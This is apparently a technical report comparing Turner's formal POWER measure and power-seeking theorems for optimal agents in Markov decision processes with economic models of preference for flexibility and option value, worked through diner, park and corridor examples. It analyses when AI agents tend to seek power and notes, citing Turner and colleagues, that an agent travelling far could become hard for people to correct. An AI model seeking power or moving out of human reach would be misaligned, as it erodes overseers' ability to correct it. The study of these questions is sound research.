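(1 − γ) × 3/4 + γ × 1/2 = 3/4 − γ/4.

Call the other state the fork, which leads to two terminal states and has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. The market has more POWER below γ = 1/3, and the fork has more above it. The table sets these states beside the others from this section, with uniform rewards throughout:

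| What the state offers | γ → 0 | γ = 1/3 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stalls, then one terminal state (the market) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Two terminal states (the fork) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Stay, or visit a neighbour and return | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Choose the order of two states, then alternate | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| One step of walking, then three terminal states | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

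The reversal affects behaviour as well as POWER, though only slightly at low discount factors. Suppose an agent must choose between going to the market and going to the fork, and every state's reward is uniform and independent. At γ = 0, it is equally likely to prefer either. At γ = 0.1, it prefers the market about 50.6 per cent of the time, because the extra stall slightly raises its expected second reward. As γ approaches 1, the probability that it prefers the market falls to one third, because only the three terminal states matter and two of them lie beyond the fork.

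Turner proves general results for γ = 0 and γ = 1 in an appendix to his dissertation. When transitions are deterministic and γ = 0, the action that seeks the most POWER leads to the state with the most next states. When γ = 1, access to RSDs determines POWER. His example has the same kind of reversal between low and high discount factors. He suggests that greedier agents might tend to accumulate short-term POWER, while very patient agents might tend to accumulate long-term POWER.

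### Why a perfectly patient agent cannot expect to gain POWER

Turner also proves that if an agent can stay where it is, staying seeks at least as much POWER as any other action when γ = 1. This follows from a lower bound on the POWER of the current state:

POWER now ≥ (1 − γ) × mean reward + γ × the highest expected POWER after one action.

An agent can already reach any option that its next state offers, with a delay of one step. At γ = 1 the delay doesn't reduce the value of those options, so no action can raise the agent's POWER in expectation. In this sense, a person who could certainly become rich already has all the POWER of a rich person. Very patient agents may still collect money on the way to a goal, but doing so doesn't raise their expected POWER. "Power-seeking" at γ = 1 therefore means avoiding losses of POWER.

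In a three-by-three grid, for example, suppose the agent can stay in its cell or move one cell up, down, left or right. Near γ = 0, POWER is about 3/4 in a corner cell, which has three possible next states, 4/5 in the middle of an edge, which has four, and 5/6 in the centre, which has five. As γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 9/10 in every cell, because the agent can walk to the best of the nine cells and stay there. Turner and colleagues prove that the POWER of two states differs by less than (1 − γ)/γ if the agent can move from each to the other in one step. At γ = 0.99, the POWER of neighbouring cells therefore differs by at most about 0.01.

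If one corner is a pit that the agent can enter but never leave, the pit has a POWER of 1/2 at every γ, while the POWER of the other eight cells still approaches 9/10 as γ approaches 1. On this grid, patience removes the advantage of a central position but greatly increases the POWER lost by entering the pit, so a patient agent's POWER depends on whether it can reverse a move.

### One agent at different discount factors

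Theorems about most reward functions do not determine how a particular agent's choice changes with γ. Turner and colleagues show that a deterministic environment has reward functions whose best action changes with γ if and only if it can force a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. In other deterministic environments, the greedy choice is optimal at every γ.

An agent's preferred plan can also change more than once as the discount factor γ increases. Suppose one path brings rewards of 0, 5 and 0, another brings 1, 0 and 6, and both then lead to the same state. The first path is worth 5γ and the second is worth 1 + 6γ², so the first is better only when γ is between 1/3 and 1/2. Turner and colleagues prove that the better of two plans can switch at most 2n − 1 times in an environment with n states, which slightly improves a bound from 1968.

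Blackwell proved in 1962 that, for every reward function, the optimal policies stop changing once γ is close enough to 1. But no single γ below 1 is close enough for all reward functions. Suppose an agent can either receive a reward of r in every step from now on, or receive nothing this step and 1 in every later step. It should take r if r is greater than γ. An agent with r = 0.995 therefore takes the immediate reward at γ = 0.99 but waits at γ = 0.999. If r is uniform on [0,1], a share 1 − γ of agents take the immediate reward, and this share approaches zero only as γ approaches 1.

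### How the claims about farsighted agents changed

*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* was an early version of the paper. Its theorems covered agents that did not discount the future, in finite deterministic environments with independent and identically distributed rewards. Turner's accompanying post made broader claims about power-seeking. He corrected them in December 2019 in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, after the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy identified a problem with his interpretation.

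Part of the problem was that agents do not always head for the state with the most POWER. The correction illustrates this with a choice between college and trade school that has the same structure as the crossroads with the inn and the station.

The other part was a theorem that linked POWER to optimality probability. It divided a state's POWER among the available plans, with each plan's share coming from the reward functions under which it was best. As a comment under the post explains, if one set of plans contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it must be at least K times as likely to contain the best plan. Each contribution is the probability that the set contains the best plan, multiplied by the average reward when it does. If the plans end in terminal states with uniform rewards, that average lies between 1/2 and 1, so it can account for at most a factor of two. The rest of the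 difference comes from the probabilities that the theorem was supposed to predict. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological" and restricted his claims about survival in games such as Pac-Man to the limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

*Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* removed that limit in July 2020 for environments with enough symmetry, and extended the results to environments that involve chance. The post also sketched proofs for rewards that were not independent and identically distributed (IID), but its author later withdrew them because the actual theorems looked different. The published paper replaces the IID assumption with orbits, which makes the results more general but less precise, since the exact share of 10/11 becomes "most". The title also dropped the word "farsighted", although the easiest conditions to meet still apply only at γ = 1 or close to it.

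Tarsney's 2025 theorems are closest to the results for γ = 1 because his agents care only about the final outcome. The theorems cannot show how an agent's choices would change if it became less patient.

In the discussion of Turner's correction, the word "farsighted" also misled one reader, who expected agents with less foresight to seek power more often. Turner replied that the discount factor γ measures how much an agent cares about later rewards, and that his theorems assume the agent can find the best plan however far ahead it extends. He agreed that gaining power would be a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. For example, a chess program that aims only to win but cannot calculate to the end of the game does well to prefer positions in which its pieces have many moves. If it could plan further ahead, it might rely less on that preference, even with the same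 discount factor.

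## When uncertainty about goals can be rewritten as uncertainty about the world

A firm that waits to see a price knows what it wants, but people also keep options open because they don't yet know what they will want. In 1979 the economist David Kreps showed how to infer this kind of uncertainty from a person's choices. His formula has the same form as the average used to define POWER, but in his model the agent itself is unsure of its goal.

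### Choosing a menu before knowing one's taste

Suppose a diner must book a restaurant today for a dinner several months away. One restaurant serves only steak, another only chicken, and a third serves both. On the night she is equally likely to crave steak or chicken, and her enjoyment of each dish depends on the craving:

| Dish | If she craves steak | If she craves chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | 10 | 2 |
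| Chicken | 4 | 8 |

Each single-dish restaurant is worth 6 on average. At the restaurant that serves both dishes, she will order whichever one she craves, so that restaurant is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9, and the flexibility premium is 9 − 6 = 3.

Kreps worked in the opposite direction, inferring tastes from choices. A diner who knew her future taste would never strictly prefer a larger menu to both of the smaller menus that make it up, because one of them would already contain her favourite dish. If she does prefer the larger menu to both, she must be unsure what she will want.

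Kreps assumed that the diner ranks all menus consistently and never ranks a menu below a smaller one that it contains. He also assumed that if adding chicken to a menu of steak is worth nothing to her, then adding it to a menu of steak and fish is worth nothing either. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, restate his result. A diner who meets these conditions chooses as if she valued each menu x by

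V(x) = Σ over s of max over b in x of U(b, s),

where s is a possible future taste and U(b, s) is the utility of item b under that taste. Dividing the sum by the number of tastes turns it into an average over equally likely tastes. The diner need not think in these terms, as long as her choices fit the formula.

### A state as a menu

Turner and colleagues define the average optimal value of a state s as

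E[V*(s)] = E[max over f in F(s) of Σ f(x)R(x)],

where F(s) is the set of visit distributions available from s. This is Kreps's formula with different labels. The visit distributions are the items on the menu, each reward function is a possible taste, and the distribution over reward functions gives the probability of each taste.

POWER leaves out the current state and rescales the remaining visits so they add up to 1. Each item on the menu then becomes a lottery over states. In the building with two corridors, the west corridor's menu contains only room A, and the east corridor's menu contains rooms B and C. With independent uniform rewards, these menus are worth 1/2 and 2/3.

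The match extends to options that add nothing, such as alternating between two neighbouring states when the agent could stay in either. At γ = 0.9, alternating produces the same expected discounted visits as staying with probability 9/19 and moving permanently with probability 10/19, so it can never be better than both. Similarly, a diner gains nothing if a restaurant offers to toss a coin between two dishes already on the menu. Dekel and colleagues make indifference to such options one of the main conditions of their theory.

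The formulas differ in who takes the average. Kreps's diner averages over her own possible tastes when she decides which restaurant to book, whereas in the power-seeking theorems only an observer averages.

### Moving the reward function into the state

Uncertainty about a reward function can always be rewritten as uncertainty about the world. Let θ label the possible reward functions, with probabilities p(θ). The original MDP has states s and an unknown reward function R_θ(s). We build a second MDP in which each state is a pair (s, θ) and the reward is

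R̃(s, θ) = R_θ(s).

Actions change s as before and don't change θ. R̃ is a single known function, so the agent now knows its objective. It is still unsure which state it is in, because it can't see θ. If it later finds out what it wants, it does so by learning θ, which is now a hidden fact about the world.

The rewriting leaves the value of every policy unchanged, because

Σ p(θ) E[R_θ(s₀) + γR_θ(s₁) + …] = E[R̃(s₀, θ) + γR̃(s₁, θ) + …].

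Both sides add up the same rewards with the same probabilities, so the best policy is the same, provided the agent receives the same information in both versions. We describe changing tastes by letting θ change over time with its own transition probabilities.

We can rewrite the diner's uncertainty about what she will crave as uncertainty about the chef. Suppose she always wants the best-cooked food but doesn't know whether the chef that night will be better at steak or chicken. If the two kinds of chef are equally likely and produce the enjoyment levels in the table, each menu is worth exactly what it was before. Economists use a similar device. Graham-Tomasi and Myers (1989) note in *On Supply Side Option Value* that we can treat the same physical good in two circumstances as two different goods, so that preferences no longer depend on the circumstances. For the diner, "steak when craving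 steak" and "steak when craving chicken" become separate goods.

The rewriting requires a common scale for the possible rewards. If we double every reward in R_θ for one value of θ, an agent that knows its reward function behaves as before, but an agent that is unsure of θ may change its plan, because that reward function now counts for more in the average over θ. A firm can measure its rewards in money, but for an agent unsure of its own goals, the modeler has to specify how much satisfying one goal is worth compared with satisfying another.

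### When uncertainty about goals creates option value

The rewriting does not change what the agent knows or when it learns it. If the agent sees θ before it acts, the value of its position, averaged over θ, is

Σ p(θ) × max over policies of V(s, θ),

where V(s, θ) is the policy's value under θ. If the agent never learns θ, it must choose one policy for all the possibilities, and its position is worth

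max over policies of Σ p(θ) × V(s, θ).

The gap between these amounts is a flexibility premium. It is an option value only if one agent is unsure when it commits itself and learns more before it makes the later choice.

The person choosing the menu must be the one who is uncertain. Suppose that half of all diners always crave steak, the other half always crave chicken, and each diner knows which group she is in. The restaurant with both dishes still gives an average enjoyment of 9, compared with 6 for the steak restaurant. But no diner would pay extra for the second dish, because she would never order it. The power-seeking theorems concern agents that, like these diners, know their own goals.

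An option can also have value for an observer who cares about the outcome. A host who wants a guest to be happy but doesn't know the guest's taste should pay up to 3 to add the second dish to the menu, because the guest will know which dish to choose. Similarly, someone who wanted an agent to do well, but had to place it in a state before learning its reward function, would have a reason to choose a state with high POWER, though the agent itself would have no such reason.

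The uncertainty must also last until the agent commits. If the diner already knows in the morning that she will crave steak, the steak restaurant and the restaurant with both dishes are each worth 10 to her. An agent in the building knows the rewards of all three rooms at the entrance. If it goes east, it does so because B or C is its best room, and it has no use for the other.

Finally, the agent must learn before it chooses from the menu. If the diner has to order her meal when she books, the second dish is worth nothing, because either dish gives her 6 on average. The theorems include no such learning, because the agent already knows its reward.

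We can change the building to meet all these conditions. Suppose the agent doesn't know the rooms' rewards at the entrance but learns them when it reaches either corridor. The east corridor then yields an average of 2/3 per step and the west corridor 1/2, so the agent should always go east and would give up as much as 1/6 per step to go east instead of west. In the power-seeking example, which has the same map and reward distribution, a very patient agent goes west a third of the time. The behavior differs because the agent here learns its reward function later.

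### What choices reveal about tastes and beliefs

If an agent does face uncertainty about its own goals, its choices may not tell us which goals it considers possible. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with a person who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. With steak, chicken and fish as the items, two different sets of three tastes explain her choices equally well:

| Dish | Utility under each taste, first set | Utility under each taste, second set |
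|---|---|---|
| Steak | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Chicken | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Fish | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

Kreps's formula gives menus of one, two and three dishes values of 4, 5 and 6 under the first set of tastes, and 3, 5 and 6 under the second. Both sets rank the menus the same way, although every taste in the first set has a tie for second place and none in the second does.

Dekel and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by allowing lotteries on the menu. Suppose the diner can choose steak or a coin toss between chicken and fish, and the restaurant then adds a coin toss between steak and chicken. Under the first set of tastes, the menu is worth 5 with or without the addition. Under the second set, the addition raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5 because one of the tastes values steak at 1, chicken at 2 and fish at 0. Under that taste, the new coin toss is worth 1.5, while both original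 options are worth 1.

"Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space" proves that a person's preferences over menus of lotteries reveal a unique set of possible tastes, as long as each taste ranks lotteries by expected utility. This uniqueness also makes it possible to compare people. If one person values extra options whenever another does, the first must have at least as large a set of tastes under which flexibility helps. The theory also drops Kreps's assumption that more options never hurt. A dieter may prefer a restaurant without dessert because she expects to be tempted, and the model represents this by giving some of her future tastes a negative weight. POWER has no counterpart to these negative weights, because each agent in the power-seeking theorems always maximises the reward function used to evaluate it.

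Even choices between menus of lotteries do not reveal how likely the diner thinks each taste is. Suppose she considers a steak craving 80 per cent likely and a chicken craving 20 per cent likely. Under the steak craving, she values steak at 6.25 and chicken at 2.5. Under the chicken craving, she values steak at 5 and chicken at 20. The steak menu is then worth 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 6, the chicken menu is also worth 6, and the menu with both is worth 9, as in the original example. Her choices between menus depend only on each taste's probability multiplied by its utilities, so raising the probability and lowering the utilities in proportion changes none of them.

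This affects POWER and optimality probability differently. An average of optimal values depends only on those products, so it is 9 in both versions. The counterpart of optimality probability is the probability that steak is the best dish, which is 50 per cent in the original and 80 per cent in the new version. Even a complete record of the diner's choices between menus would therefore not determine it.

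To separate beliefs from tastes, we need something whose value doesn't vary with taste, and Dekel and colleagues suggest money. If the diner's craving affects how much she values food but not how much she values money, the amount she would pay to switch dishes fixes the scale of each taste. Dekel and colleagues leave open which patterns of choice would justify that assumption.

Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, uses publicly observable events instead. In his example, a retailer signs a contract today that lets her choose tomorrow's order from a supplier. She will learn privately whether demand is high or low. The contract can't depend on demand, but it can depend on a public measure of consumer confidence. She values a contract g at

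V(g) = Σ over i of φ(i) × Σ over s of μᵢ(s) × max over q in g(i) of U(q, s),

where i is the level of confidence, φ(i) is its probability, s is the level of demand, and μᵢ(s) is the probability of that demand given i. The set g(i) contains the orders that the contract allows at that level of confidence. The model thus includes uncertainty about the world, through i, and about the retailer's own profit function, through s.

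Suppose high and low confidence are equally likely, and a contract option that matters only when demand is high offers some chance of a large delivery. If the retailer values a 10-point increase in that chance under high confidence as much as a 30-point increase under low confidence, she must consider high demand three times as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. Her profit from the delivery cancels out because it is the same in both cases. If a similar trade shows that she considers low demand a third as likely when confidence is high as when it is low, then her probability of high demand must be 75 per cent under high confidence and 25 per cent under low confidence.

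The method fails if consumer confidence gives the retailer no information about demand, since both ratios are then 1 and any probability of high demand would fit. In general, the public events must produce at least as many linearly independent sets of beliefs as there are relevant tastes. The method also assumes that confidence affects the retailer's beliefs but not her profit at a given level of demand. Sadowski shows that choices between contracts can't test this assumption, because any choices that fit a model in which both vary also fit one in which only beliefs vary. The beliefs are therefore unique only if we have another reason to accept the assumption.

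### Tastes that keep changing

Kreps's diner chooses one menu and eats one meal, so the discount factor plays no part in her decision. Krishna and Sadowski (2014), in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, extend the theory to an endless series of choices in which tastes change at random. In a 2012 version by Krishna and Sadowski, the simplest case has taste shocks that are independent over time. We can write the value of a menu in that case as

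V(x) = Σ over s of μ(s) × max over (c, y) in x of [U(c, s) + γV(y)].

Each item on the menu combines consumption today, c, with a menu for tomorrow, y. The agent learns today's taste, s, before choosing, but doesn't yet know tomorrow's.

Krishna and Sadowski prove that choices reveal both the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about its tastes. The equation suggests why. The value of tomorrow's menu, γV(y), doesn't depend on today's taste, so it can serve the same purpose as money in Dekel and colleagues' work. If we doubled U for one taste and halved its probability, the agent would give up less of today's consumption for a better menu tomorrow whenever it had that taste, and we could observe the difference.

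Patience and the desire for flexibility are therefore separate features of an agent. Krishna and Sadowski show that a greater preference for flexibility corresponds to more widely spread beliefs about future tastes. In the dinner example, suppose steak is worth 12 or 0 instead of 10 or 2, and chicken 2 or 10 instead of 4 or 8. Each dish is still worth 6 on average, but the menu with both is now worth 11 instead of 9. The premium increases even though the discount factor stays the same.

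The discount factor determines how much of today's enjoyment an agent would give up for a later premium. Return to the original enjoyment levels and suppose the diner, who craves steak today, can accept a one-off gift in exchange for eating only steak from tomorrow onwards. She loses 6 on each later day when she craves chicken. The gift must be worth at least the following amounts:

| Daily chance that the craving switches | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
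|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 27.0 | 297.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 19.3 | 285.6 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A more patient diner demands a larger gift whenever her craving can change. If it never changes, she demands nothing, however patient she is. The bottom row is closest to the power-seeking theorems, in which the agent knows its reward function, which stays fixed.

Part of the effect in the upper rows comes from counting more dinners. Multiplying each amount by (1 − γ)/γ, the factor used in POWER, gives the average loss per dinner. When the craving has an even chance of switching each day, this average is 3 at every discount factor, so a diner who paid for the second dish through a daily charge starting tomorrow would accept the same maximum charge however patient she was. When the daily chance of switching is 10 per cent, the average rises with the discount factor, from 1.0 to 2.1 to 2.9, because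 a patient diner gives more weight to dinners far enough away for her taste to have changed. *Randomly evolving tastes and delayed commitment* (Krishna and Sadowski, 2021) studies this link between the persistence of tastes and the desire to put off commitment.

Uncertain tastes can also affect markets. In a 2010 working paper, Krishna and Sadowski apply their model to an economy in which a representative consumer owns an asset that produces the goods people consume. Asset prices in this economy are more volatile when the consumer has a stronger preference for flexibility.

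### Uncertain demand and uncertain supply

Environmental economists had already separated uncertainty about what people will want from uncertainty about what will be available. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, considered services such as national parks and hospitals, which people rarely use and can't easily restore once closed. Someone who may never visit a park might still pay to keep it open, but a park that relies on entrance fees collects nothing from them.

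Later economists compared two measures of this benefit. The option price is the largest certain payment that a person would make in advance to keep the park. The expected surplus is the average of what the person would pay after learning whether they wanted to visit. They call the option price minus the expected surplus "option value", but this is narrower than the option value defined earlier, so this report calls it the "surplus adjustment". It reflects attitudes to risk and, unlike quasi-option value, doesn't require learning before the decision to keep the park.

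Schmalensee (1972), in *Option demand and consumer's surplus*, found that the adjustment can be positive or negative. In the same year, Krutilla, Cicchetti, Freeman and Russell concluded that it can never be negative. Anderson (1980), in *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, traced the disagreement to two extra assumptions made by Krutilla and his co-authors. They assumed that a person has the same income in every circumstance, and that a given income brings the same utility in every circumstance once the park is available. Let P be the option price, Sᵢ the surplus in circumstance i, πᵢ the probability of that circumstance, and mᵢ the value of an extra unit of money in it after the person has paid P. For a risk-averse person,

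Σ πᵢmᵢ(P − Sᵢ) ≥ 0.

Together, the two assumptions make the mᵢ equal. The mᵢ then cancel, so P is at least the expected surplus. Without the assumptions, P can be lower.

For example, suppose a resident has an income of 100 and is equally likely to be well or ill next year. If well, she will want to visit the park, and losing it would be as bad as losing 50 of her income. If ill, she can't visit. Her utility is the logarithm of her income, multiplied by 3 when she is ill because she then needs money more. The option price solves

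ln(100 − P) + 3 ln(100 − P) = ln 50 + 3 ln 100,

which gives P = 15.9. Her expected surplus is ½ × 50 = 25, so the adjustment is −9.1. The other cases use the same method:

| Value of money when ill, compared with when well | Option price | Expected surplus | Surplus adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 40.5 | 25 | +15.5 |
| Equal | 29.3 | 25 | +4.3 |
| Three times | 15.9 | 25 | −9.1 |

She is risk-averse in every row. The adjustment is negative in the last row because a payment she must make whether she is well or ill takes money from her when she is ill and needs it most. If she could pay only when well, she would pay up to 50, which also averages 25. Krutilla and his co-authors make assumptions that rule out such cases, and Anderson considers those assumptions too strong for most practical decisions.

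The resident would still pay 15.9 to keep the park open, even though the adjustment is negative. The expected surplus already includes the benefit of deciding whether to visit after she knows her state of health, which corresponds to the premium in Kreps's example. The adjustment only corrects that surplus for the risk in paying beforehand.

*Option value* (Bishop, 1982) considers uncertain supply. Suppose the resident is certain to be well, but the park has an even chance of closing unless she pays to protect it. Her option price is 29.3 and her expected surplus is again 25, so the adjustment is positive. The payment removes a risk to her welfare by guaranteeing her the park, and she values money the same way throughout.

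Freeman objected that a project can also create uncertainty. He argued that the adjustment could have either sign if no park exists now and a project has an even chance of providing one. Graham-Tomasi and Myers show that the sign also depends on how we measure the benefit. With the same logarithmic utility, the resident would pay up to 29.3 for this project, which is more than her expected surplus of 25. But she would accept a fixed payment of 41.4 to go without it, while the amounts she would accept after learning the outcome average 50. The adjustment is +4.3 by the first measure and −8.6 by the second.

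Option value could still be negative if we rewrote uncertain demand as uncertain supply. We could keep the resident's preferences fixed and treat her illness as a fact about the world that makes the park useless to her. Money when ill and money when well would then also be different goods, and a payment of 15.9 would still reduce her welfare more when she was ill.

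## One decision worked through under four kinds of uncertainty

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to state L, where the agent stays forever. Right leads to a corridor, C, for one step, and then to a choice between states A and B. The agent stays forever in the one it picks. The rewards of all four states are independent and uniform on [0,1]. This example is constructed for the comparison, and its map has the same shape as the earlier choice between a room and a junction. The four cases below use the same map and reward distribution and differ only in what the agent knows.

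Let the rewards in the four states be x, c, a and b. Rescaled to an average per step after the start, the three plans are worth:

- left: x
- right, then A: (1 − γ)c + γa
- right, then B: (1 − γ)c + γb

The corridor gets a weight of only 1 − γ because the agent spends one step there and every later step in the final room. The numerical examples use γ = 0.9 unless stated otherwise.

### Case 1: each agent knows its reward

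In the first case, the world is deterministic and each agent knows all four of its rewards from the start. Only an observer is unsure which reward function an agent has. An agent should go right if

x < (1 − γ)c + γ × max(a, b).

As with the room and the junction, the share of reward functions that favour going right is the average of the right side:

(1 − γ)/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

At γ = 0.9, this share is 65 per cent. It would be exactly one half if the corridor led only to A, so the excess comes from the second room.

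No individual agent values having a choice between the rooms. Take an agent with rewards of 0.55 at L, 0.3 in the corridor, 0.8 at A and 0.4 at B. Its best plan is to go right and then to A, which is worth 0.75. If we delete B, it follows the same plan and still gets 0.75. It would also lose nothing by committing to A at the start. It would give up some reward to keep A, but only because A is the room it wants.

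Deleting B from every agent's map hurts the agents that wanted B. As γ approaches 1, B is the best of the three permanent states for a third of agents, and they lose an average of 1/4 per step. The average loss across all agents is therefore 1/12 per step, but each agent knows in advance whether it is in that third.

### Case 2: an agent with a known goal learns what the rooms pay

Now suppose there is one agent that wants only money, and the rewards are payments. It knows L pays ℓ per step. It doesn't know what A and B will pay, but it will find out in the corridor, before choosing between them. This is a small version of the investment problem, in which the agent itself is unsure about the world.

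The agent will pick the better room when it knows the payments, so it expects 2/3 per step from the final room. The corridor pays 1/2 on average. Going right is worth

(1 − γ)/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6,

and the agent should go right unless ℓ is higher than this. At γ = 0.9, it refuses a certain 0.64 per step and accepts 0.66.

If we delete either A or B, going right is worth only 1/2. The loss is γ/6, or 0.15 per step, for a total discounted loss of 1.35. The agent loses the full amount only if L's reward is at most 1/2. If L's reward is 0.6, the agent switches to going left after the deletion and loses only 0.05. If L's reward is 0.7, the agent was already going left and loses nothing. These losses are also the agent's option value, since they measure how much better it does by choosing between the rooms later than by committing to its best plan now.

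Chávez and Shachter (2013), in *Decision Flexibility*, work through a similar problem about where to hold a party. An outdoor party is worth 100 if the sun shines and nothing if it rains. An indoor party is worth 40 in sun and 50 in rain. With a 70 per cent chance of sun, a host who must commit should choose outdoors, which has an expected value of 70. But the host can also set up on the porch, wait for a forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time, and then move the party. The forecast and the move cost 6 in total.

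The porch serves the same purpose as the corridor. Moving outdoors after a sunny forecast and indoors after a rainy one is worth 79.3 on average before costs and 73.3 after them. The forecast therefore produces a flexibility premium of 9.3, of which about 3 remains after costs.

Imperfect news also lowers the premium in the corridor. Suppose the agent hears only which room is better, and this advice is right 90 per cent of the time, however far apart the payments are. The room it chooses pays 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.63 on average, and the premium falls from 0.15 to 0.12 per step.

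### Case 3: the agent learns its own reward later

In the third case, the agent knows how the world works but is unsure of its own reward function until it reaches the corridor. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies this kind of uncertainty with an AI assistant and a human. The human knows the reward function and reveals it at a later time that the assistant can't influence. The paper compares the assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who does well to wait near many likely customers.

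They prove that the value of the assistant's plan has two parts: the average reward it expects before the news arrives, and the discounted POWER of the state it is in when it learns its reward. In the corridor example, the average reward is 1/2 in every state, and POWER is 2/3 in the corridor and 1/2 at L. Measured from the first step after the start, the two directions are worth

right: (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

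left: (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 1/2 = 1/2.

The agent should therefore always go right, whereas in case 1 only 65 per cent of agents did. If L instead gives a reward of ℓ under every reward function the agent considers possible, the agent should go right unless ℓ is above 1/2 + γ/6. Deleting a room reduces its expected return by the same amounts as in case 2. The numbers match because we can rewrite uncertainty about rewards as uncertainty about the world if the possible reward functions share a scale.

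*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), a paper on choices between menus, treats uncertain tastes and expected news about the world as separate reasons to value flexibility. In the corridor decision, however, the option value is the same for both.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli show that when average rewards are equal across states, as they are here, the agent should maximise its expected discounted POWER at the moment it learns its reward. The agent itself then has a reason to seek POWER. When average rewards differ, the agent has to weigh them against POWER. If the corridor's average reward were 0.2 instead of 0.5, going right would be worth 0.62 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.43 at γ = 0.5, so the agent should go left in the second case.

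*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) also uses "option value" for what an agent should preserve while it is unsure of its reward and expects to learn more. Its agent has to balance earning reward now, learning about the reward, and keeping its options open. Going right does the last two, and neither has value without the other. The agent could do nothing with the knowledge if it learned its reward function on reaching L, and it would have no decision to improve if the corridor led to a single room.

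The news might also fail to arrive. If the agent has a probability p of learning its reward in the corridor and must otherwise choose a room blindly, the premium is pγ/6. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli obtain a general result for agents with the same chance p of learning their reward at every step. Until it learns, such an agent should act as if it had the known reward function

(1 − p) × average reward in s + p × average optimal value of s,

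with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Applied to the corridor, this gives the same premium of pγ/6.

The chance of learning may depend on where the agent goes. According to the same paper, an agent that travels too far may become hard for people to reach and correct. If going right reduced p, it would reduce the premium in proportion.

### Case 4: the agent never learns

When p is zero, the agent must choose between A and B without knowing which it prefers. It may discover its reward after entering a room, but by then it can't leave. Both rooms have an average reward of 1/2, so all three plans are worth 1/2. The agent goes right only if the reward at L is less than 1/2. Deleting either A or B doesn't lower the agent's expected reward.

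Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result behind this. They consider an agent that has watched an expert and formed beliefs about the expert's reward function, and must now choose a policy of its own. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend only on how often the policy visits each state. The average of such a sum is the same sum applied to the average rewards:

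E[w · R] = w · E[R].

The agent can therefore replace all the possible reward functions with their average and solve an ordinary MDP. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts this proof to a method for learning rewards from behaviour. In the corridor example, the average reward is 1/2 everywhere and each plan's weights add up to 1, so every plan is worth 1/2. The argument fails in case 3 because the agent picks its room after learning R, so the weights change with the rewards.

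Worrying about choosing badly gives an agent in case 4 no reason to prefer the corridor. As γ approaches 1, the best of the three permanent states has an average reward of 3/4, and each plan falls short of it by 1/4 on average. Chávez and Shachter show that minimising this expected shortfall always selects the same action as maximising the expected payoff, because the payoff of the best action in hindsight doesn't depend on what the agent chose.

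POWER does not account for the lack of learning, because its definition assumes that the agent acts optimally for each reward function. The corridor's POWER is still 2/3 in case 4, although the agent can expect only 1/2 from the final room. Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER for agents with limited knowledge, which gives the correct figure of 1/2. They note that if an agent follows the same policy whatever its reward function, and rewards are independent and identically distributed, its POWER under this version is the average reward.

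### Why the share equals the price

In case 1, the formula 1/2 + γ/6 gives the share of reward functions for which going right is better. In case 2, it gives the expected value of going right. To see why these are equal, let x be the reward at L, and let r be the value of going right once the rewards are known. The share in case 1 is the probability that x is below r. Because x is uniform on [0,1], this probability equals the average of r, which is the expected value in case 2.

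To separate them, we can fix the reward at L instead of drawing it at random. As γ approaches 1, an agent in case 1 goes right if either A or B is better than L, which has probability 1 − ℓ². An agent in case 2 compares ℓ with 2/3:

| Reward at L | Case 1: share going right | Case 2: share going right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 0% |
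| 0.9 | 19% | 0% |
| Average over all values from 0 to 1 | 67% | 67% |

Agents in case 1 split between the two directions at every value of ℓ shown, because they already know whether A or B suits them. Agents in case 2 all have the same information and act alike. An observer who saw two thirds of agents go right, without knowing their rewards for L, couldn't tell the cases apart.

Individual decisions also differ, even though the averages match. If we draw the same rewards in both cases, the two agents go in different directions 16/81 of the time, or about 20 per cent. The agent in case 1 averages more per step, 0.750 compared with 0.722, because it knows what A and B offer before it gives up L.

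### Changing the spread of rewards

The share and the price also separate if we make all the rewards more alike. Suppose each reward is uniform between 1/2 − h and 1/2 + h, so the original example has h = 1/2. The better of two rooms then has an average reward of 1/2 + h/3, and going right in case 2 is worth

(1 − γ)/2 + γ(1/2 + h/3) = 1/2 + γh/3.

The premium is now γh/3, which approaches zero as h does. An agent gains little from being able to choose between two rooms that are almost equally good.

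The share in case 1 does not change. The probability that x falls below r is now (r − 1/2 + h)/(2h), and its average is

(γh/3 + h)/(2h) = 1/2 + γ/6.

Narrowing the range moves every reward closer to 1/2 in the same proportion, so each agent still ranks its three plans in the same order. The share stays the same because it depends only on those rankings, but the price changes because it depends on the size of the differences between rewards.

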